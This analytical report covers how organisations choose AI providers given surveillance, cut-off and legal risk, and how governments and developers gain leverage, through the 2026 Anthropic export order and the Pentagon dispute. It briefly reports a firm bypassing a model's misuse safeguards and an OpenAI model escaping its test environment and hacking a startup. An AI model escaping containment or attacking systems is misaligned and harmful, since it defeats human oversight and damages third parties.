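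Suppose the firm would lose $20 million if a rival obtained the designs, and $1 million if it lost the AI service without warning and had to switch. The firm has no evidence that either outside service is safer, so it assumes both are equally likely to leak. It assumes its own server would be half as likely to leak as either service if a competent person ran it, and budgets $100,000 a year for staff and backup.

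| | Metered Opus 5.5 | Metered Large 4 | Own model on rented H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly cost | $86,000 | $12,000 | $307,000 |
| Leak of designs | 0.2% × $20m = $40,000 | 0.2% × $20m = $40,000 | 0.1% × $20m = $20,000 |
| Sudden cut-off | 1% × $1m = $10,000 | 0.5% × $1m = $5,000 | 0.1% × $1m = $1,000 |
| **Total** | **$136,000** | **$57,000** | **$328,000** |

Large 4 is cheapest, but the table doesn't include the value of a better model. Opus costs about $80,000 more in total, or $200 per employee. If an hour of work costs $50, Opus covers the difference if it saves each person four more hours a year than Large 4 does. That seems likely to us for software engineers, and less likely for staff who mostly draft letters.

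If the chance of a leak through Opus were ten times higher, at 2%, the expected loss from leaks would be $400,000 and the total for Opus would be $496,000. The firm's own server would then be the better of the two, as it is whenever the chance of a leak through Opus is above about 1.2%. A tenfold rise in the chance of a cut-off would not change the choice, because it would bring the total for Opus to only $226,000.

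The server's advantage also depends on who runs it. If a badly kept server had a 1% chance of leaking the designs, its total would be $508,000, and Opus would again be slightly cheaper, even with a 2% chance of a leak.

The chance of a leak in these sums is an assumption, and the firm cannot easily check it. Nobody publishes a count of designs that companies have lost through AI providers, and a victim of espionage may never find out. The firm could therefore be wrong by a factor of ten without knowing it, which is enough to reverse the choice. Expected loss also leaves out how bad the worst case is. A 0.2% chance of losing $20 million has the same expected loss as a certain bill of $40,000, but only the first could bankrupt the firm. The sums are still useful for identifying which assumption to investigate, which here is the chance of a leak.

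The firm can't do much about that probability, but it can limit the damage from a leak. It chooses Opus for everyday work but uses a small open-weight model, on a workstation with no internet connection, for complete drawings of its most valuable compressors. It also opens a metered account with Mistral, which costs almost nothing until the firm uses it, and switches one department to it for a day every three months. This gives the firm a fallback if Washington or Anthropic cuts off its access to Opus, as Anthropic might after a Chinese takeover of the firm.

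The most likely failure in a firm like this is that staff keep using personal accounts. An engineer who finds the approved system awkward may paste a drawing into a free chatbot at home, where the company's contract and settings don't apply. A metered bill makes this easier to notice. If the firm expected to pay about $7,000 a month and the invoice is for $700, either people are hardly using AI or they are using it somewhere else. The firm could find out which by checking its network logs for visits to consumer chatbots.

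### A ministry with three kinds of document

The economics ministry of a medium-sized EU country wants AI for all its staff, who write press releases, decide on companies' grant applications, and draft cabinet papers on trade talks with the United States.

The ministry's main worry about the cabinet papers is the United States, because American negotiators would gain from reading them and American law lets agencies collect them. Other EU governments might also want to see them. The grant files hold applicants' finances and personal details, so the ministry worries about hackers and its own legal liability as well as foreign agencies. Press releases are written to be published, so no one needs to spy on them.

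The organization finds that its staff's favorite chatbot comes from an American developer and runs on an American cloud company's servers in the EU. American authorities can compel both companies to hand over data. If the organization chose Le Chat, the main provider would be a French company that uses American subcontractors.

The law then removes some options. National secrecy rules require an approved system for classified cabinet papers, which excludes any ordinary chatbot. For the grant files, the GDPR requires a contract that limits what a supplier does with personal data, and a legal basis for sending any of it abroad. The EU's proposed assurance levels don't bind the ministry yet. Raconteur reports that the EU aims to adopt the law that would set them in the last quarter of 2027, so a contract signed now should let the ministry leave without a penalty if the service doesn't meet the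 new requirements.

The ministry could use the American service for everything. Staff would get the best models, but the trade position would pass through companies that answer to the other side in the talks. The ministry could instead put everything on an isolated system in its basement. That would protect the cabinet papers well, but people translating a published report would have to use a slower, weaker model, and some would probably go back to their phones.

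The ministry chooses the third arrangement, which separates the documents.

| Documents | System | Main remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Public | The American service, under a business contract | Cut-off |
| Grant files | Mistral Large 4, run by a locally owned cloud company | Orders from the ministry's own country, and hackers |
| Cabinet papers | The same model on the ministry's own machines, with no internet connection | Insiders and physical access |

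Large 4 suits the second and third systems because Mistral says it trained the model from scratch on European infrastructure. DeepSeek's model is somewhat more capable and needs less hardware, but its political training could distort an answer about China in a trade paper.

The two systems fall under different licence terms. KIberblick explains that anyone may run Large 4 internally without paying Mistral, but a company that sells access to the model as a service needs its own licence. The ministry should ask the cloud company for proof that it has one, because a licence dispute could end the service, just as a sanctions order could.

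Machines without an internet connection also don't update themselves, so the ministry's staff will have to carry each new version across by hand. That includes any version with the stronger safeguards Mistral plans to add in the coming months, having found that Large 4 could help people attack other computer systems.

Splitting the work creates a risk that an official will put a document in the wrong system. A grant file can become a cabinet paper when a minister takes an interest in the applicant. The ministry therefore requires any document of uncertain status to go to the stricter system.

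The ministry could make the mistake of choosing a local server with a foreign administrator. The locally owned cloud company might hire an American firm to look after its servers at night, and that firm's staff could then open the grant files, even though the contract names a local company and the servers are in the capital. The access log would show logins by another company's employees or from another country. If the cloud company won't share the log, the ministry should assume that a foreign firm has access.

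A ministry probably also has a written exit plan for replacing the American service within a week, but the plan is untested if no official can say when staff last carried it out, how long it took and what stopped working.

### A checklist for judging the choice

Because secret surveillance may never become public, a customer can judge its choice by checking whether the decision is based on facts and whether people follow it, rather than waiting for a leak.

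1. Can the person responsible name the state they fear most and say what it would do with the data?
2. Is there a list of every company that can read the prompts, with the states that can compel each one, and has anyone checked it in the past six months?
3. Has someone qualified confirmed in writing that the law allows this use for each kind of document?
4. Did the customer test at least two alternatives on its own work?
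5. If the decision relied on probabilities, did anyone change them tenfold and record what happened?
6. Do the usage figures match the number of people who are supposed to be using the system?
7. Who logged in as an administrator last month, and from where?
8. On what date did the customer last switch to its backup, and how long did that take?
9. Which events would reopen the decision? They should include a new owner, a new subcontractor, a change of model and a change in the law.

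## Who gains leverage over frontier AI developers

A customer's choice of provider also affects who can put pressure on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models. If a European ministry leaves an American developer for a French one, the American company loses foreign revenue and the US government loses a way to threaten the ministry. If enough customers switch, this could change how developers bargain with governments.

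A government or customer has leverage over a developer if it can make the developer lose more by refusing a demand than by complying. If a change would cost a company $50 million, threatening to cancel a $10 million contract won't persuade it to make the change, but threatening to shut it out of a $2 billion market probably will. The company also has to believe the threat, which is harder if carrying it out would badly hurt whoever made it.

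### Watching and cutting off

In a 2019 article, the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman used the term "weaponized interdependence" for the way states get leverage from international networks. Banking and the internet, for example, depend on a few central companies. A state with jurisdiction over those companies can watch what passes through them and cut other countries off from them.

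The US government can monitor customers of American AI services through the surveillance laws described earlier, and cut them off through sanctions and export controls. As Chavez explains, the Treasury can forbid American firms to deal with a named person or organisation, and the Commerce Department can restrict the supply of American technology by country, use or the customer's nationality.

The power to cut off service and the power to read what customers send don't combine well against the same customer, because a customer who has been cut off no longer sends anything. Each cut-off also gives other customers a reason to leave.

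A government can sometimes change what a company does just by threatening it. In February 2026 the US Treasury proposed to bar American banks from holding accounts for MBaer, a Swiss bank that was already appealing a Swiss order to revoke its licence. The next day MBaer dropped its appeal and went into liquidation, although the Treasury never finalized the proposal.

### How an alternative provider changes a bargain

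Suppose a European country has a tax on American technology companies that raises $200 million. The US government threatens to stop American companies from supplying AI to the country's public services unless it drops the tax.

| The country's position | Cost of giving in | Cost of refusing and losing the service | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No other provider is ready | $200m | $500m | Give in |
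| It has tested a European provider | $200m | $120m | Refuse |
| The European provider needs American software updates | $200m | $300m | Give in |

The $120 million covers the cost of switching and the value lost by using a weaker model. If Washington knows the country can switch for that price, it may never make the demand. But an alternative that depends on American updates gives less protection, because Washington can interrupt the updates too.

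The country also has to judge how likely Washington is to carry out its threat. Even if the country has no other provider, refusing has the lower expected cost when the chance of a cut-off is below 40%, since 40% of $500 million is $200 million.

The same alternative is less useful against the developer. If the country wants a contract term worth $20 million, the developer can ignore a threat to leave, because leaving would cost the country $120 million.

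### The June 2026 order

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that asked leading developers to submit their most capable models voluntarily for government security tests before release. A week later Anthropic launched Fable 5 to the public, a model related to Mythos 5, which has strong hacking abilities and which Anthropic had kept more restricted.

Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) sets out both sides' accounts of what followed. Another company, reportedly Amazon, showed that it could bypass Fable's safeguards against misuse. David Sacks, formerly the White House's senior AI adviser, said the flaw was serious and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the flaw was narrow and exposed only minor problems, which the government already knew about and which other public models shared.

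On the evening of Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, even inside the United States. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Rozenshtein points out that some of them might have been needed to fix the flaw.

Anthropic couldn't reliably tell which users were foreign, so within hours it disabled both models for everyone. An American hospital lost access because of an order about foreigners. Fable had been public for only three days, according to Arab News' *Anthropic cuts access to powerful AI models over government ‘national security’ order* (2026).

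Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend, according to Fortune (2026). The company was also preparing to go public, and Semafor observed that a company would struggle to do so at a valuation near $1 trillion while a key product was off the market.

On 26 June, a second letter from the Commerce Department let "certain trusted partners", including their foreign employees, use Mythos 5. It also restored access for Anthropic's foreign staff. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) adds that the approved partners were American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. The letter did not give allied governments access, and Fable stayed unavailable.

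The Commerce Department ended the controls on both models on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*. Anthropic started restoring access the next day (Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026)). Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* reports that the company had added more safeguards by then. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests (Fortune (2026)).

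The government had clear leverage over Anthropic, because extra safeguards probably cost the company far less than keeping its two best models off the market while it courted investors. But the government also had a reason to settle quickly. As Rozenshtein notes, a long ban could have shaken confidence in the whole American AI industry.

### Whether access to a model is an export

The Commerce Department had never used export controls to restrict access to a working AI model. These controls usually cover things a foreigner receives, such as a chip or a technical design. Giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can also count as an export.

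Someone who sends Fable a prompt gets an answer but does not receive the model. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that treating this as a release of the model's technology is "a considerable stretch". According to Mayer Brown, the department advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests that the department did not already have that power.

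The government could reply that a foreign company can use a model's answers to train its own model, as American agencies later accused DeepSeek of doing. The Harvard essay answers that engineers can similarly sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the finished version, yet the rules don't treat giving that version to a foreigner in America as an export.

Rozenshtein also raises the possibility that some answers are themselves controlled technology because they could help someone carry out a cyberattack. However, the letter restricted the models as a whole and didn't identify any particular kind of answer.

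The order's scope was also hard to justify. One of the two rules the department cited concerns military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia, but the order applied equally to people elsewhere, such as a nurse in Lyon. Mayer Brown accepts that concern about foreign intelligence services had a factual basis, but found no precedent for a worldwide restriction on those grounds.

We think the critics have the better argument about ordinary users, though the government would have a stronger case for controlling the weights. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, but the controls ended a week later and no court appears to have decided the question. Anthropic had complied within hours, so the government got results in 18 days without needing a strong legal case.

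### An earlier cut-off at the International Criminal Court

The US government has shown that it can disrupt a foreign institution's technology through sanctions. It sanctioned Karim Khan, chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, over the court's arrest warrant for Israeli Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu. Khan then reportedly lost access to his Microsoft-hosted email.

Microsoft told the British Parliament that the court had decided to disconnect Khan. Chavez recounts that the company corrected this statement after reports that it had warned the court to cut him off or lose the service entirely.

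The reports concern one man's email account, though people often describe this as Washington switching off the whole court's email. Everyone else's account was also under threat. In October 2025, the German newspaper Handelsblatt reported that the court would replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, a German open-source package.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon tried to use its leverage earlier in 2026, with a different result. It wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for every lawful purpose. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

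Anthropic was protecting Americans from their own government, so its restriction would do nothing for a customer in Lyon. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes a policy that allowed military users to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out some intelligence collection. Foreigners still have to rely on the weaker safeguards in American surveillance law.

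On 24 February, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had "many other vendors to choose from". He gave the company three days to accept. If it refused, he would label it a "supply chain risk", a term in procurement law for suppliers that could expose military systems to sabotage or spying. He also raised the opposite possibility of declaring Anthropic essential to national security and compelling it to supply Claude under the Defense Production Act.

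Amodei refused. On 27 February Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The formal label followed in early March.

The contract itself gave the Pentagon little leverage. It was worth up to $200 million over two years. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, an investor's guide, reports that Anthropic's annualized revenue had reached $47 billion by May, so the contract was worth up to about 0.2% of revenue per year. Hegseth's ban on dealings with contractors was a far bigger threat. Anthropic told the court that it could lose billions of dollars in 2026, and more than 100 business customers contacted the company with concerns.

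Anthropic still didn't concede. It said that dropping the restrictions would erode the purpose its founders created it for. It may also have had a practical reason, since Semafor reports that most of its fights with the White House improved its reputation among the engineers it wanted to hire. A company deciding whether to concede can therefore consider its purpose and its ability to hire, as well as lost sales.

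### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for public criticism and had no evidence that the company would sabotage its models. She also noted that on 4 March, a Pentagon official had written to Amodei about a possible deal, "I think we are very close here", one day after the formal decision to label his company a danger.

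A federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon on 25 September in the case over the label under the other law. The majority pointed to restrictions built into Claude that had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). The judges accepted that the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would build more limits into the model in future (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

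Lin had found that Anthropic can't access, change or shut down a model once it is running on the Pentagon's systems. The two findings can be reconciled, because a company that can't alter a delivered model can still decide how to train the next one. But the Pentagon and outside cloud companies test each new model before use, which makes hidden changes less of a concern.

The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, wrote that a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" was not the kind of risk the law covers. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) also notes that Lin's ruling remained in effect. The Pentagon could therefore keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' military work, but the wider ban on dealing with Anthropic stayed blocked.

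On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

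### What foreign governments can threaten

A foreign government's simplest threat is to close its market. This worked for Italy against OpenAI, which changed ChatGPT because losing the Italian market would have hurt it much more than the changes did. The threat failed against DeepSeek, which decided it could do without that market.

The GDPR caps fines at 4% of annual turnover, which would be nearly $1.9 billion for a company with $47 billion in turnover. However, regulators calculate the cap from the previous financial year, so a fast-growing developer's maximum fine can be small compared with its current income. Anthropic's revenue, for example, was running at only about $1 billion a year at the start of 2025.

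Public contracts give most governments less leverage. The European Commission's €180 million sovereign cloud programme might matter a great deal to Mistral but much less to an American developer. Governments could have more influence if they bought jointly, or if banks and hospitals adopted the same standards.

Frontier developers need land and electricity for enormous data centres, and both are scarce. A country that can supply power quickly therefore has something to offer them. In May 2025 the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced plans for a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, and OpenAI joined a project to build one gigawatt of it.

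The Emirates needed American chips for the campus, and Washington wanted to keep China from getting them. The two governments agreed on security standards, audits and joint oversight. In return, the Trump administration promised continued access to chips as long as the Emirates kept to the security terms. Officials called the promise "ironclad" after a meeting in spring 2026, according to Chavez.

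The United States and the Emirates can now hurt each other. The Emirates could put pressure on the companies at the site, including by demanding data they process there, and Washington could stop the supply of new chips. The Emirates gain leverage once developers have spent billions on buildings they can't move. But chips go out of date within a few years, so the Emirates will keep needing Washington's approval for replacements. Washington's promise isn't a law, and a later administration could break it, though doing so would somewhat damage America's reputation as a supplier.

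None of these threats would have kept Fable running in June. A foreign government can fine an American developer for leaving, but it can't exempt the company from US government orders. After the order, leaders of the G7, a group of large democracies, reportedly discussed a way for vetted allies to regain access. They needed the US government's agreement, because Anthropic had no power to grant access.

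### Customers who can switch

The Pentagon is the best example of a customer that could leave. Fortune reports that by mid-June the Pentagon said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models and would no longer depend on a single provider. The figure is the Pentagon's own, but it suggests that even a customer with sensitive systems can move much of its work to other providers within months.

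Most customers have little power on their own. The German compressor maker in the earlier example would spend about $86,000 a year on Claude Opus, so Anthropic wouldn't change its policies to keep that business. The manufacturer's tested backup protects it from a sudden price rise or a cut-off but doesn't give it the power to set terms. Losing many customers at once would put more pressure on a developer, which is why Hegseth's threat to Anthropic's dealings with contractors was so serious.

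The effect of leaving a provider also depends on where the customer goes. OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. Competition between American developers therefore gave the American government more leverage, because it could punish one company and buy from another. A European firm that moves from Claude to ChatGPT puts some pressure on Anthropic without putting any on the American government.

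### Developers who withhold service

A developer can also make threats, because it can refuse to supply a model or switch off a service. Chavez points out that SpaceX limited Ukraine's use of its Starlink satellite internet service without an order from the US government. Anthropic also went further than any law required when it refused to serve companies under Chinese control.

How much power this gives a developer depends on how the customer gets the model. If a ministry uses Claude over the internet, Anthropic can end its access within hours. A copy that already runs on the Pentagon's systems would keep working, so Anthropic could only threaten to withhold the next version. A developer has even less control over open weights that a customer has downloaded.

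A developer's home government can try to override its refusal, as Hegseth threatened to do to Anthropic with the Defense Production Act. The government didn't follow through, possibly because it had other suppliers. Without them, it would have needed Anthropic more, which would have given the company more bargaining power but also given the government more reason to compel it.

A developer can't easily escape by moving abroad. The June order required a licence to send the models themselves out of the country, and while such an order is in force, a developer can't legally take its most valuable product without a licence. It would also leave behind much of its staff and computing power.

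### Does a divided market weaken Washington?

Some expect Washington to lose power if countries increasingly choose their own AI providers, because customers will have alternatives. Others expect it to gain power, because American developers will lose foreign income and depend more on business at home.

The first view is right about foreign customers. As in the hypothetical tax dispute, having a tested alternative can make a frightening threat bearable. Customers who leave also reduce the number of conversations that American agencies can demand. But European customers have barely begun to leave, and German firms' use of the main American chatbots rose in 2026. The best open-weight model is only about three months behind the leading closed ones, but it is Chinese, which makes it unattractive to many of the governments that fear Washington.

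The second view is more persuasive about developers. Suppose an American company earns $6 billion in revenue at home and $4 billion abroad. If it loses half its foreign revenue, the domestic share rises from 60% to 75%. A threat like Hegseth's, which would scare off domestic customers, would then endanger a larger share of its revenue. The company would also have less money to survive a long dispute.

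Export controls, by contrast, threaten foreign sales, so a developer with few customers abroad has less to lose from them. The June order also hurt sales at home, but only because Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from American ones. If developers learn to separate them, they would lose less revenue under a similar order. The order would also be less embarrassing for the government, which could then use such orders against foreigners more often.

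We think a divided market would weaken Washington's leverage over foreign customers and strengthen its leverage over American developers. The evidence is thin, since both of the main disputes involved the same company and the same administration. The result could differ if a European or Chinese developer overtook the American ones, because Washington would then risk losing its own industry by treating it too harshly.

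### What happens to safety regulators

Safety regulators also bargain with developers. A regulator that wants a company to test a model for dangerous abilities or delay its release needs to be able to threaten a penalty that would cost the company more than complying. The EU's AI Act, for example, allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover for companies whose general-purpose models break its rules.

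If Europeans move to local providers, European regulators gain influence over those providers but lose some over American ones. Suppose access to Europe is worth $3 billion a year to an American developer, and a safety demand would cost it $2 billion. The developer would comply. If half its European customers left, access would be worth only $1.5 billion, and the developer might leave Europe rather than comply. Regulators would lose much less of their ability to enforce cheap demands, such as publishing test results, than expensive ones.

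Foreign competition also gives developers an argument against regulators at home, who may not want to delay an American model while customers can switch to a Chinese one. Fable was unavailable for 18 days, about a fifth of a three-month lead. A regulator could probably defend a pause that long for a serious danger, but a six-month review would be much harder to defend.

Even so, American officials gained influence over safety in June. On the day of the second letter, another developer said it had limited the launch of its new models to a small group of partners at the government's request, although it had received no public order. Chavez took the Fable order as a sign that "voluntary" might mean little in the administration's testing scheme, and this launch supports that reading.

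Giving the government more influence doesn't necessarily make AI safer. The Pentagon penalised Anthropic for insisting on too many restrictions, and less than four months later the Commerce Department penalised the company for safeguards the department considered too weak. A developer watching both disputes might conclude that it should stay on good terms with officials, whatever its safety policy.

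The September ruling makes that concern more serious, because the judges treated Claude's built-in restrictions as evidence for excluding it. The American technology trade association CCIA warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the decision widens what counts as a supply chain risk. Anthropic argues in its request for a rehearing that companies could now face punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

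AFPI, a think tank close to Trump that supported the government in court, replies that a company can decline military work but shouldn't become part of military systems and then keep a private veto over lawful operations. That is a reasonable argument for letting the Pentagon switch suppliers, which Anthropic had offered to help it do, but not for stopping contractors from using Claude for work unrelated to the military.

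Clear rules would make it easier to tell a safety decision from a political one. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* says the government should publicly describe the threat it saw in Fable and explain what a company must do to remove it. Mayer Brown suggests the Commerce Department could define dangerous capabilities in a public rule that applies to every developer. Shortly before the June order, Amodei had called for the government to have the power to block dangerous models, based on outside assessments and with protection against political favouritism.

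Congress has begun to consider such a power. In July, after an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and hacked a startup, a Democrat and a Republican in the House introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (DW, *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models*, 2026).

### Could Washington limit itself?

Chavez proposes that the United States bind itself to limits on its powers over allies and trusted partners that accept security commitments in return. He would focus the protection on systems the public depends on, such as hospitals and power grids.

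Under his rules, the US government could cut off a partner only for listed reasons, such as evading sanctions, stealing model weights or a serious security breach. It would normally have to name the law it was using, give notice and let the partner fix the problem. A complete cut-off would be a last resort, and even then essential public services would keep running. If the danger came from a model rather than a customer, the government would have to choose the narrowest restriction that dealt with it.

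For data, he wants the surveillance law from Congress and would also build on the Justice Department's policy of asking the customer first. American investigators would normally approach a foreign public body or critical service directly, or go through its government.

He suggests starting with the American AI Exports Program, which gives diplomatic and financial support to selected sales of American technology. Each deal would commit the government to the limits and commit the companies to protections such as customer-held keys and exit plans. Congress could later extend successful terms to all American providers.

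The United States has accepted this kind of restraint before. After the public learned in 2006 that the Treasury was taking European payment data from SWIFT, the international bank messaging network, European governments won limits and oversight. In 2000 the United States stopped deliberately degrading the civilian GPS signal, and in 2007 it decided to build future satellites without that capability. The GPS precedent is stronger because a later president can't easily use a feature the satellites don't have.

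A promise about AI would be easier to break. Chavez recognises this, so he ultimately wants a law, but at first he relies on deals that a president could abandon. He argues that breaking a public promise has consequences. That may restrain an administration that values its reputation among allies, but it would do little to help a hospital in a dispute with one that doesn't.

The exceptions in Chavez's rules are another weakness. Officials could have described the Fable flaw as a serious security breach, or used his faster procedure for emergencies. The rules would still have helped, because an order against every foreigner was clearly not the narrowest choice. They probably wouldn't have helped Karim Khan, because the United States isn't a member of the International Criminal Court, and an administration that sanctions the court's prosecutor is unlikely to call the court a trusted partner.

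The rules would also do little for private individuals. A French ministry might receive notice of a demand for its data, but a French shopkeeper would not. Section 702 surveillance would remain secret, so even a protected ministry couldn't check whether the agencies were following the rules.

Washington may not want to make such an offer anyway, because advance notice gives a customer time to prepare an alternative. In the hypothetical tax dispute, having one ready was enough to defeat the threat, so a government that likes being able to make such threats would lose much of their value by promising notice. Chavez argues that Washington should still make the offer, because allies who fear a cut-off will build their own systems or turn to Chinese ones.
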